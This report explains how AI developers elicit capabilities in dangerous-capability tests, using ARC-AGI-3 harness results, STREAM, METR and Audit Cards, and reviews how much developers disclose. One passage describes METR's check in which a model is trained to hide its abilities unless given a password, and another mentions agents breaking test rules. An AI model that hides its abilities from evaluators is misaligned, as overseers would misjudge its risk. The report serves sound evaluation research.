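# Mandatory disclosure of how AI developers elicit capabilities in testing

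## Why does a capability test depend on how hard the tester tries?

AI developers test new models to find out what the models can do, including whether they could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In a capability test, testers give the model a set of tasks and score the results. Developers publish some of these results in a model report, which many call a system card or model card. Capability elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance on a task, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, computing budget or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Mandatory disclosure would require developers to report how they did that work, so that outsiders could judge whether the testing was thorough.

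Developers base safety decisions on these tests. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, several large developers have named in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and other measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. The developers then test for those capabilities, and a result below the threshold supports a finding that the model is safe enough without extra protection. That finding can be wrong if the testers got less out of the model than someone else could. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score the testers recorded and the score the same model would have reached with better methods.

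### One task, from prompt to score

ARC-AGI-3 is a convenient example because its makers publish their testing code, their model settings and replays of the runs. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, and its tasks are small puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a version in which the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a handful of keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to act, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and get through a series of levels. Researchers call multi-step work like this agentic.

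Before the first move, the tester has to pick a model version. The foundation, a nonprofit usually known as ARC Prize, writes a configuration for each model that fixes its name, reasoning level and limit on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The exact version matters. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build instead of the public one, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

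Safeguards hardly matter in a puzzle game, but they can determine the score on a biology test, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same zero as one that doesn't know the answer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore includes distinguishing refusals from real limits in its list of practices that make comparisons between models reliable. Testers can also switch filters off or use a version of the model without refusal training.

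The prompt in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper has five short sentences, beginning "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It contains no hints about strategy, and every model gets the same text.

A scaffold then connects the model to the game. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for multi-step work; ARC Prize and many others call it a harness. At each turn, it sends the model the current grid and some record of what has happened, finds a move in the reply and passes it to the game. This involves small decisions, such as how to handle a badly formed structured reply. The scaffold in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* requests another reply, but a stricter one could count the turn as lost.

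Tools change what a model can do. ARC Prize leaves tools such as code execution and web search off by default and promises to disclose any exception. When it ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in an outside scaffold that let the model write and run code, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then separate programs for combat and for predicting guards' routes. ARC Prize treats results from that set-up as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

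The tester also chooses how many tries the model gets at each task and how those tries become a score. ARC Prize uses a single run. Other tests give credit if any one of several tries works. The software developer Simon Willison relays one such result, Astra's 99.2% "within four attempts" on a reverse-engineering test. The choice makes a large difference, since a model that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it at least once in four tries about 76% of the time, if its tries are independent.

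Inference compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. Testers set it partly through the reasoning level, which governs how much text the model generates for itself before it replies, and partly through cut-offs. *ARC-AGI-3* scores each completed level by dividing a strong but typical human's number of moves by the model's and squaring the result, with a cap on the credit for beating the human. A model that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level. To save money, the foundation stops the model at five times the human count, when completing the level would earn only about 4%. This limit therefore has little effect on the model's score, but it could lower the score substantially on a test that gives full credit for a late success.

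The last choice is whether and how to fine-tune the model. Adapting a model with the right data, training method and settings can raise its score on the kind of task the test contains. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps systems specially prepared for *ARC-AGI-3* off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure how models handle problems nobody prepared them for. A tester who wants to know what a determined misuser could get out of a model has good reason to fine-tune it for the tasks being tested.

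### Two scores for one model

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two headline scores for Astra on the same day. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives scores on the non-public part of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer built for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and replaces older material with a summary when the record grows too long (compaction).

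OpenAI had already explained why this should matter so much. Its staff had reviewed attempts by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to find out why it scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. This account deserves some suspicion because OpenAI was explaining its own product's poor performance, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction with Astra on games the public cannot see.

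ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort under each harness, from none to the maximum (costs here are to the nearest thousand dollars):

| | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: score | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Standard: cost | $50,000 | $38,000 | $48,000 | $41,000 | $37,000 | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter: score | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
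| Provider Adapter: cost | $23,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 | $19,000 | $18,000 | $17,000 |

The two headline figures come from different levels of effort. At the same maximum effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, still a gap of 36 points. Reasoning effort matters a lot under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the other, where Astra on the lowest setting beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The better runs were also cheaper, so "effort" in elicitation cannot just mean money spent. It is hard to explain why Astra did twice as well under the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little, and with one run per setting, it is hard to tell whether that was chance. Every run also cost more than the $10,000 ceiling in ARC Prize's testing policy, which is a small reason not to treat a general policy as a record of what testers did on a given day.

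Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to see how a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. François Chollet, a co-founder, said in July that he accepts general-purpose settings open to all customers "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores can mislead when they are reported without naming the harness. TNW found that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both from the Standard harness.

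These results come from puzzle games with fixed rules and definite goals. A score on them doesn't show whether Astra could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and the 36-point gap might not reappear on such tasks.

Public numbers for dangerous capabilities are more limited. After Astra's launch, OpenAI changed the older Sol model's published score on ExploitBench, a cyber benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW, drawing on reporting by Fortune, attributes the higher score to a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. If that is right, more inference compute roughly doubled the score. The evidence is weak, however, because the account is second-hand and OpenAI told Fortune it was looking into reversing the change. Willison also gives Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, which cannot be reconciled with either number without knowing how OpenAI ran each test.

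### Why a low score needs more proof than a high one

Suppose a developer has set a threshold *T* above which a model needs extra safeguards. If testers record a score *s* and the elicitation gap is *g*, which is zero or more, then the best score anyone could have drawn from the model is *s* + *g*.

If the measured score *s* is at or above the threshold *T*, so is *s* + *g*, however large the gap *g* is, so the model has reached the threshold even if the testers made little effort. If *s* is below *T*, the model is below the threshold only when *g* is smaller than *T* − *s*, and nobody observes *g* directly. With an imaginary threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a tester who used only the Standard harness would have recorded 62.7% for Astra and called it safely below the threshold. That would be correct only if the gap were less than 17.3 points, but the actual gap was at least twice that.

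High scores also need checking, because they can overstate a model's ability. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public *ARC-AGI-3* games by replaying moves that humans made, so its score is not evidence of any model's ability. An outsider can catch this kind of problem by looking at the run. A low score is harder to audit. A transcript may show a broken tool or a scaffold that fails to retain information, as the records of Sol's games did, but it can't show whether the model would have scored higher with a prompt that nobody tried.

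Developers also have less reason to question a weak result when it helps clear a model for release. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways weak results can do this. A developer can show that the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one it has already judged safe to release. Or it can show that the model fails to get novices past a step that experts regard as an obstacle to an attack, such as laboratory technique. Strong results lead to safeguards or to further, more expensive testing. The incentive is an inference from how these frameworks work. It doesn't require bad faith, and the Forum does not accuse anyone of weak testing. OpenAI investigated Sol's 7.8% because the number made a good model look bad. A team that gets a reassuringly low number on a bioweapons test a week before launch has no such motive to investigate.

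A developer's incentive to test less hard varies by capability. Cyber skill helps sell a model, and OpenAI advertised a perfect ExploitBench score when it launched Astra. The worry is greater for tests of weapons-related biology, where a high score mostly brings cost and delay.

### Why testers have no standard recipe

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation raised performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The paper also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and describes current methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer from one model or task to another. These problems are reasons to doubt that regulators could simply prescribe how much effort testers make.

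Early work on *ARC-AGI-3* shows that an elicitation method that succeeds on one task can fail on another. The foundation behind it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other public games with the same underlying model. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% without a harness to 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. A rule requiring the successful harness would have produced excellent elicitation in the first case and none in the second, even though the paperwork would have been the same.

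The AI Security Institute has settled on a checklist for its own staff. Some of it is ordinary experimental practice, such as choosing a baseline, deciding on the type of analysis, running a pilot and keeping test answers out of the material used to develop the method. Researchers also share their failures as well as their successes, so that colleagues don't repeat dead ends. The rest is a matter of craft: before accepting a score, staff look for egregious failures and fix them, check that the model is using its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as norms that are still changing, and has set up a working group to maintain them. Such norms would be hard to fix in law, which is one reason why reporting standards such as STREAM call for developers to describe their methods.

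How much effort is enough also depends on which attacker the testers are imitating. The institute points out that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, in the expert knowledge needed to write good prompts and check the answers, and in how much computing they can afford. Testers imitating a lone novice with a chat window can get a very different score from testers imitating a well-funded team running many copies of the same model, and both scores can be accurate. A reader who sees only one score needs to know which attacker the testers imitated.

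## What would a developer have to report for outsiders to judge that effort?

A reader needs to know which attacker the testers had in mind and how well they imitated that attacker. Judging the imitation requires about ten pieces of information: the model version, the active safeguards, the prompts, the number of attempts, the tools and scaffold, any fine-tuning, the limits on tokens and time, the staff hours, the checks for runs that failed for trivial reasons, and the results under other conditions.

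For chemical and biological tests, a published standard already covers most of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for a model report. STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The standard applies to benchmarks and only partly fits red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find weaknesses, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps human participants.

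### How STREAM grades a report

Three lead authors each expanded an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti, drawing on gaps they had noticed in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to grade two real model reports, and the authors reworded criteria in response.

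STREAM is designed so that a company's safety team can meet it without much extra work, and it omits or revises criteria that reviewers considered sensitive. Its criteria therefore reflect what developers might plausibly accept as well as what readers need.

Each of the 28 criteria has a "minimum" and a "full credit" level. A report earns half a point for meeting the whole minimum, one point for also including all or most of the full-credit information, and nothing for anything less than the minimum. The information has to appear in the model report itself, although a developer may withhold sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and attests to them. In the authors' view, a report that earns less than a full point on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests.

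The grade measures only reporting, so a developer could run a weak test, describe it exactly and earn full marks. The authors intend this and warn against using the grade to decide whether a model is safe. Reed (2025) has since used the standard to compare model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Three of the criteria concern elicitation. They cover the model version, safeguards, and all the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities.

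### Model version and safeguards

To meet the minimum requirement on model version, a developer must state which versions it tested, whether any of them was identical to the released model, and whether each had its full safeguards or a reduced set. For full credit, a developer that tested only other versions must also estimate how their capabilities differ from the released model's. The estimate can be a short description in words, because there is no established method for making it.

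A developer would have to report which version of the model it tested and how much it estimates the released version differs. This would reveal the error of testing an early version and then releasing a better one. A low score from a half-finished model is weak evidence about the finished one. Readers would still have to trust the developer's estimate, since outsiders rarely have access to the earlier version.

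At minimum, a developer should state which safeguards were active in each test and whether the testers tried to get around them or used a modified model. For full credit, it must also describe how hard they tried, for instance in hours, or explain why they didn't try. If refusals affected the result, the developer should disclose how much, for example by giving the number of questions the model refused.

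The number of questions a model refuses can change what its score means. A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and refuses another 20 scores 40%, but it might have scored as high as 60% if it had answered every question.

A model with its safeguards turned off isn't always the strongest version, however. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, which did better on two chemical and biological tests with safeguards than without them, possibly because the extra training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. A developer that reports scores only for the version without safeguards could therefore understate what the model can do. Outsiders could spot this if the developer reported scores for both versions.

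Developers can also limit a model's skill directly. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Anthropic deliberately limited its Fable 5 model's abilities in frontier AI research. An outside tester who measured that skill would get a score for the limited model, so readers would need to know about the limit to interpret the score.

### Prompts and attempts

STREAM's last elicitation criterion covers prompts, sampling, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and resource limits. To meet the minimum, the developer lists the methods and describes them briefly. For full credit, it describes them in "a high degree of detail", including the fine-tuning data, how it designed the prompts, the limits on tokens or time, and sampling parameters such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are.

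Putting all this under one grade is a weakness. Full credit requires only "all or most" of the extra information, so a developer could omit its token limit and still earn the point. Graders could also reasonably disagree about what counts as a high degree of detail, even though the grading was meant to minimize subjective judgment.

A sample prompt can expose an ambiguous instruction or an answer format that the grader will reject, but even a complete set of prompts can't show whether a better one was missed. A description of how testers designed the prompts is more useful for judging effort, because it can show whether they used the first wording they thought of or compared dozens, and whether they refined the prompts on the test questions, which would inflate the score. STREAM requires sample prompts only "if possible", so a developer can earn full credit without publishing any.

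A developer would have to report how it scored repeated attempts as well as how many it allowed. Extra attempts raise a score when any correct answer earns credit, but they can lower it when testers require a majority of the answers to be correct. For example, a model that gets a question right 30% of the time has only about a 16% chance of getting it right in at least three of five independent attempts.

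One of STREAM's model answers describes a developer that generates five responses to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. This rule assumes that an attacker could also identify the best response. Testers can do so because they have the marking scheme, but an attacker who can't tell a good laboratory protocol from a bad one would have to pick at random or try them all.

The same label can refer to different scoring rules. "Pass@2" usually means that a model gets credit if either of two independent tries works. *AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses it to mean that the model passes within two rounds of feedback from a simulated user. The two figures measure different things because feedback gives the model a chance to correct a specific mistake.

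The useful figure for judging testers' effort is the number of tries they allowed the model. The number it actually made is a poor measure. *ClinLens* (2026) compares six scaffolds on the same 126 clinical data analysis tasks. Runs with more recorded attempts did not consistently end in more correct answers, perhaps because agents retry most when they are stuck.

### Tools, fine-tuning and limits

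For every test, a developer has to state at least whether the model had tools or a scaffold. For agentic tests, the developer must also describe the scaffold or how they built it, and outline the tools and the computing environment. If the scaffold is open source, the developer can name it instead of describing it.

A description of the test setup can show that the model lacked an obvious tool, such as a web browser for a research task. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a model with a weak scaffold produced only plans for selecting training data, but the same model produced usable selection rules with a strong one. The paper therefore argues that researchers should report scaffolds as rigorously as they report models.

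Readers also need to know whether the model could use the scaffold properly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used a scaffold called OpenClaw because it works with models from different companies. In a pilot run, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use OpenClaw effectively, so the researchers switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Without the pilot, they could have accurately reported a poor score and a reputable scaffold, and readers would have had no reason to suspect a mismatch.

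The share of a model's tool calls that the scaffold rejected as badly formed can help outsiders judge that effort. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another benchmark for agents, reports this share for each model, and it was 3.3% across 14 models. A much higher rate for one model would suggest a problem with the set-up, though a low rate doesn't prove that the scaffold was good.

Outsiders learn little from a report that mentions only "custom fine-tuning," which could mean training a model to stop refusing or training it on thousands of expert solutions to similar problems. Removing refusals brings out abilities the model already has, while training on expert solutions can make it better at the task. For full credit, STREAM requires a description of the data, which should show which kind of training the testers did. The description can also reveal contamination, where the training examples include answers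 to the test. But a description such as "expert-written biology questions" could cover 200 examples or 200,000, and it wouldn't show whether other data or settings would have worked better.

Token and time limits count only towards full credit, although a low limit can hold a score down. Reporting how much of each limit the model used would help readers see whether the limits affected the score. In the AI research study, neither agent fully used its computing resources, and the experts who reviewed the work mainly criticised the agents' choice of experiments and data, which more computing power probably wouldn't have improved. If half the failed runs had ended at the token limit, a reader would have good reason to think the score was too low.

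Token totals can be incomplete too. For three of the systems in *ClinLens*, the saved logs omit some calls to the model, so the paper presents their totals as lower bounds. A developer that reports tokens should state what it counted.

### Staff hours and spurious failures

STREAM has no criterion for the staff time spent on elicitation. It mentions hours as one way to describe attempts to bypass safeguards, but a developer can otherwise omit them without failing any criterion. Its invented example of a good answer does include staff time, with six researchers working on elicitation for eight weeks.

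*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for describing the circumstances of an audit, meaning any formal evaluation of a model. The researchers wrote it after reviewing 25 papers on AI testing and interviewing experts. It covers who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, whether they had conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. Under resources, it includes how many people took part, how much time they gave and whether the schedule allowed comprehensive testing. Several interviewees described a tension between careful evaluation and commercial pressure to release models quickly.

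The number of hours spent on testing is the best item on the list for identifying a rushed test. If two people spent three days on a difficult cyber evaluation, a reader can reasonably doubt that they found the model's limits. A high total is weaker evidence of a good test, since a team can spend a month repairing servers or pursuing a bad idea. The figure is more useful with a description of the testers' experience, which *Audit Cards* also recommends reporting.

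How the staff handled failed runs is more revealing than how long they worked. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, has the most specific advice on this of the three schemes discussed here. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) divides failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and are easy to fix. The software might cut off the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds or hand in its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left.
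- Real failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model might misunderstand a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix on one task that could cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less would produce more mistakes elsewhere.

Testers first work on a set of practice tasks, where they fix every spurious failure and try to fix the most important failures of other kinds. They then run the real test. If a spurious failure occurs there, they can fix the fault and repeat the run, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. An outsider can then read the transcripts and check whether the testers classified the failures fairly.

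A developer could report how many failed runs fell into each category and what the testers did about them. Readers could then tell whether a 20% score meant that the model couldn't do the work or that the software kept crashing. Much would still depend on the testers' judgment, and METR's *autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that misclassifying failures can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. The guide also says the method is labour-intensive, but that a small, experienced team can hopefully complete it in a month.

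METR also suggests testing the evaluation team itself. A researcher trains a model to hide its abilities unless it sees a password, and the team then tries to elicit those abilities without the password. If the team's score is much lower than the score with the password, its methods are too weak. METR doesn't treat this test as a hard requirement, but the result would be valuable to report because in this test the researcher knows the size of the elicitation gap.

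### Repeated runs and alternative conditions

STREAM's criterion on uncertainty requires at least a confidence interval or a similar measure for each main score. Full credit also requires the number of runs. This helps readers avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones. On a test of 50 independent, equally weighted questions, a score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 14 percentage points either way, so a model that scores 55% may be no better than one that scores 50%.

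Confidence intervals don't help detect weak elicitation. If a search tool is broken, ten runs will give similar low scores and a narrow interval around a number that understates the model's capability.

Results under alternative conditions are more helpful. Some of these comparisons are ablations, which repeat a test with one component removed or changed. To meet STREAM's minimum standard, a developer must report results with major changes that matter for safety, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that it made no such comparison. For full credit, it must give summary statistics or explain why it has none. Changing only the sampling method usually doesn't count. STREAM illustrates the format with an invented table in which scores rise as the model gets a better scaffold and more compute.

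Such results show whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped. If better tools added ten points and a larger token budget added another eight, further work would probably have added more. If several serious attempts to improve elicitation didn't raise the score, a large elicitation gap is less likely, though an untried approach might still reveal one. For scaffolds, *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* proposes reporting results at several levels of help, from an open instruction to a fully scripted procedure.

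Such comparisons are the best evidence about the elicitation gap that a developer can give without releasing its methods. Oddly, STREAM gives full marks to a developer that ran none if it explains why. The rule makes sense in a reporting standard, but a reader who sees the grade could easily assume the developer ran the comparisons.

### Where the schemes disagree

STREAM and METR's guidelines differ mainly in how much testing they expect. A developer can meet STREAM by stating that it did no fine-tuning, whereas METR expects at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and working independently. STREAM requires developers to describe the scaffold, while METR wants testers to use the best one available and, if they have several versions of the model or scaffold, the best-performing combination.

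METR also asks testers to read every final test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why, while STREAM has no such requirement. At the end, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, which a second team could later try to disprove. STREAM instead requires a forecast of how much the model's performance might rise with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the developer plans to release the model openly.

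*Audit Cards* and STREAM differ in what they cover about people and methods. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues want reports to include the testers' expertise, pay and conflicts of interest, as well as the changes that would make the results out of date. STREAM covers the qualifications of the people who grade answers or provide a human comparison, but not those of the people who elicit the model's performance. *Audit Cards* covers methods less fully than STREAM. It includes a question about scaffolds and tools but leaves most technical detail to other guides, and Staufer and colleagues told their interviewees that elicitation techniques were outside the project's scope.

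When a developer tests its own model, the conflict of interest is obvious, so the questions about expertise and time add more to STREAM than the questions about who paid whom.

None of these schemes comes with strong evidence that it works. STREAM checked whether different graders would reach similar conclusions, but not whether readers of a complete report could tell strong elicitation from weak. METR had not carried out a full evaluation by its own method when it published the guidelines, and calls them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Later work hasn't settled on one approach. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a deliberately permissive standard instead of a fixed checklist. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which requests comments on voluntary guidance, the US standards agency NIST describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

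### What changes for agentic tests

A developer can describe most of the set-up for a question-and-answer test in a paragraph. Agent tests need a longer description, because an agent may work for hours in a computing environment that affects what it can do, and small differences in software can change the result. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) began with two published scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark. One team had used the official agent software and the other had used its own. Someone had also relabelled the official version in the meantime, and it was still unclear after an afternoon of reading which score to cite.

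Developers would have to report the exact version of each scaffold they used. *Claw-Eval* avoids commercial coding agents because their makers keep updating them, and nobody can reproduce an old score after an update.

Under STREAM, developers testing agents report the number of subtasks instead of questions, and they must explain what counted as success to get full credit. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a longer list of things to report, including how the environment resets between runs, whether the agent has internet access and passwords, and how often a person steps in. It also separates tasks that an agent attempted from those it completed, completed within the rules, and completed with outside confirmation. An agent that gets into a computer by breaking the test's rules has shown a dangerous ability, but a developer might record the run as a failure.

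Attempts and token limits also become harder to define, because an agent can correct itself many times within one run, so "one attempt" might involve hundreds of actions. *ClinLens* leaves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, out of its analysis of attempts because its recorded turns aren't comparable with the other systems' attempts. Repairs to the software can also affect the result. In the AI research study, the researchers dealt with a bug by restarting the session, and the agent lost some of its context each time. A developer should report such restarts, because a long task with six interruptions is harder than the same task with none.

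The table shows which question each item helps a reader answer and the level at which STREAM requires it.

| Item | Question it answers | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Did the testers use the released model or a weaker one? | Minimum |
| Active safeguards | Did the model fail, or did it refuse? | Minimum; extent of refusals for full credit |
| Prompts and their design | Did the testers look for wording that worked? | Brief description for the minimum; design process for full credit |
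| Attempts and scoring rule | How many chances did the model get, and how did the testers choose among its answers? | Sampling method for the minimum; number of test runs for full credit |
| Tools and scaffold | Did the model have the equipment it needed? | Minimum; more detail for full credit |
| Fine-tuning data and method | Did the testers train the model for the task, or only to stop refusing? | Brief description for the minimum; data for full credit |
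| Token and time limits | Did the test cut the model off too early? | Full credit |
| Staff hours | Did the testers have time to improve on their first result? | None, except as one way to describe attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Checks for spurious failures | Did runs fail because of faults that were easy to fix? | None |
| Uncertainty | Could luck explain the score? | Confidence interval or similar for the minimum; number of runs for full credit |
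| Alternative conditions | Was the score still rising when the testers stopped? | Results, or a statement that there are none, for the minimum |
| Agent's environment | What could the agent reach? | Outline for the minimum |
| Human help and restarts | Did anyone assist or interrupt the agent? | None |

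## How much of this do developers publish now?

The leading developers usually publish the model version, the tools and, for some tests, the number of attempts. They publish much less about prompts and fine-tuning. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the companies with the fullest model reports, so other developers probably publish less.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three model reports against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so a low grade doesn't mean a company ignored the standard. All three companies had voluntarily promised to test for chemical and biological risks, and their reports were among the most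 detailed available at the time.

For most tests, two of the three authors graded the model report separately. Each compared it with every applicable criterion, noted the passages that supported a judgment and wrote a short explanation. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where they could and by majority vote in a few cases. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. The Gemini report had only one initial grader because time was short. All three authors had helped to write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own idea of good reporting. They accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of the grades.

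Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests that people grade and those for tests that a model grades, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Reed and colleagues combined the best reporting they could find on each of the 23, from any of the three companies, into a hypothetical report. Even that report fully met only eight criteria and partly met another eight.

The real reports did much worse at documenting individual tests. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

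Full details of elicitation were among the seven items missing from all three reports. The companies gave some basic information, but readers couldn't tell whether a score was close to the model's real ability or would have been higher with more tailored methods. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have held these details back for security or commercial reasons, or may not have thought to include them.

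Some of the other gaps would take almost no work to fill, and each company could have improved its report by copying the others. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Anthropic and OpenAI included human scores for the one virology test that appears in all three reports, but they left out the labelled confidence intervals that Google DeepMind gave.

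### How an answer format can hide progress

That shared virology test also shows how a small choice by the testers can mislead readers. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find what went wrong in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Its new model, o3, and an older one, o1, both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

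The harder format can reveal differences between models that score similarly in the easier one. A model gets full credit in the easier format for recognising one correct statement, but in the harder format it must recognise them all. Reed and colleagues think both models may have reached the limit of what the easier format could measure. The format may not explain the whole difference, however, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

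OpenAI named the format in the model report, and at the time SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But OpenAI didn't warn readers that the choice of format might affect the comparison. It included such a warning for ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple choice to written answers. A false tie could matter, because developers sometimes clear a new model by comparing it with an older one they already consider safe.

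### Code and prompts

Outsiders who can repeat a test don't have to rely on the developer's description of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) checked whether 13 companies had released the code and prompts needed to repeat tests of their flagship models. Twelve had published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts for them. Only IBM had done so for tests of its model's risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google failed both checks for the same o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 models that Reed and colleagues examined.

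This requirement is stricter than STREAM's, which doesn't require developers to release prompts. It also gives no partial credit, so a company that releases half its prompts scores zero, the same as one that releases none.

IBM and AI21 Labs let anyone download their flagship models, so they may have less to protect than a company that only sells access. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also released theirs for download and failed both checks, so that can't be the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues point to incentives, since good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could bring lawsuits.

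### Model reports in the first half of 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers newer models from nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of the index's 37 indicators is how clearly a company explains its elicitation methods for tests of dangerous capabilities.

The table compares one biology test and one cyber test for each of three models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It relies on the Future of Life Institute's summaries of the companies' reports. Those summaries often give examples instead of full lists, so a dash means only that the summary doesn't mention the item. The company's report might. A few entries describe a company's biology or cyber tests in general. Google's weapons questions also cover chemical, radiological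 and nuclear topics. "Extended thinking" and "Deep Think" are settings that make a model reason for longer before it answers.

| Model and test | Attempts and scoring | Tools and scaffold | Reasoning and prompts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7: long virology tasks | – | Agent scaffold with biology and search tools | Extended thinking in most biology tests | Tests included versions without refusal training |
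| Claude Opus 4.7: Cybench | Ten tries per challenge | "Think" tool for reasoning between steps | Extended thinking off; default effort and temperature | – |
| GPT-5.5: protein-binding task | Pass@4 | Computer and browser | – | Outside testers received versions that refuse less |
| GPT-5.5: professional hacking challenges | Pass@12 from 16 runs | Linux machine with attack tools | – | Outside testers received versions that refuse less |
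| Gemini 3.1 Pro: open-ended weapons questions | – | – | Deep Think; some questions over several turns | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro: "key skills" cyber benchmark | – | Software that enforces a multi-stage procedure, with command line, Python and web search | With and without Deep Think | – |

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI released the same model versions that they had tested in the final round. Google DeepMind changed its model after that round but described the changes.

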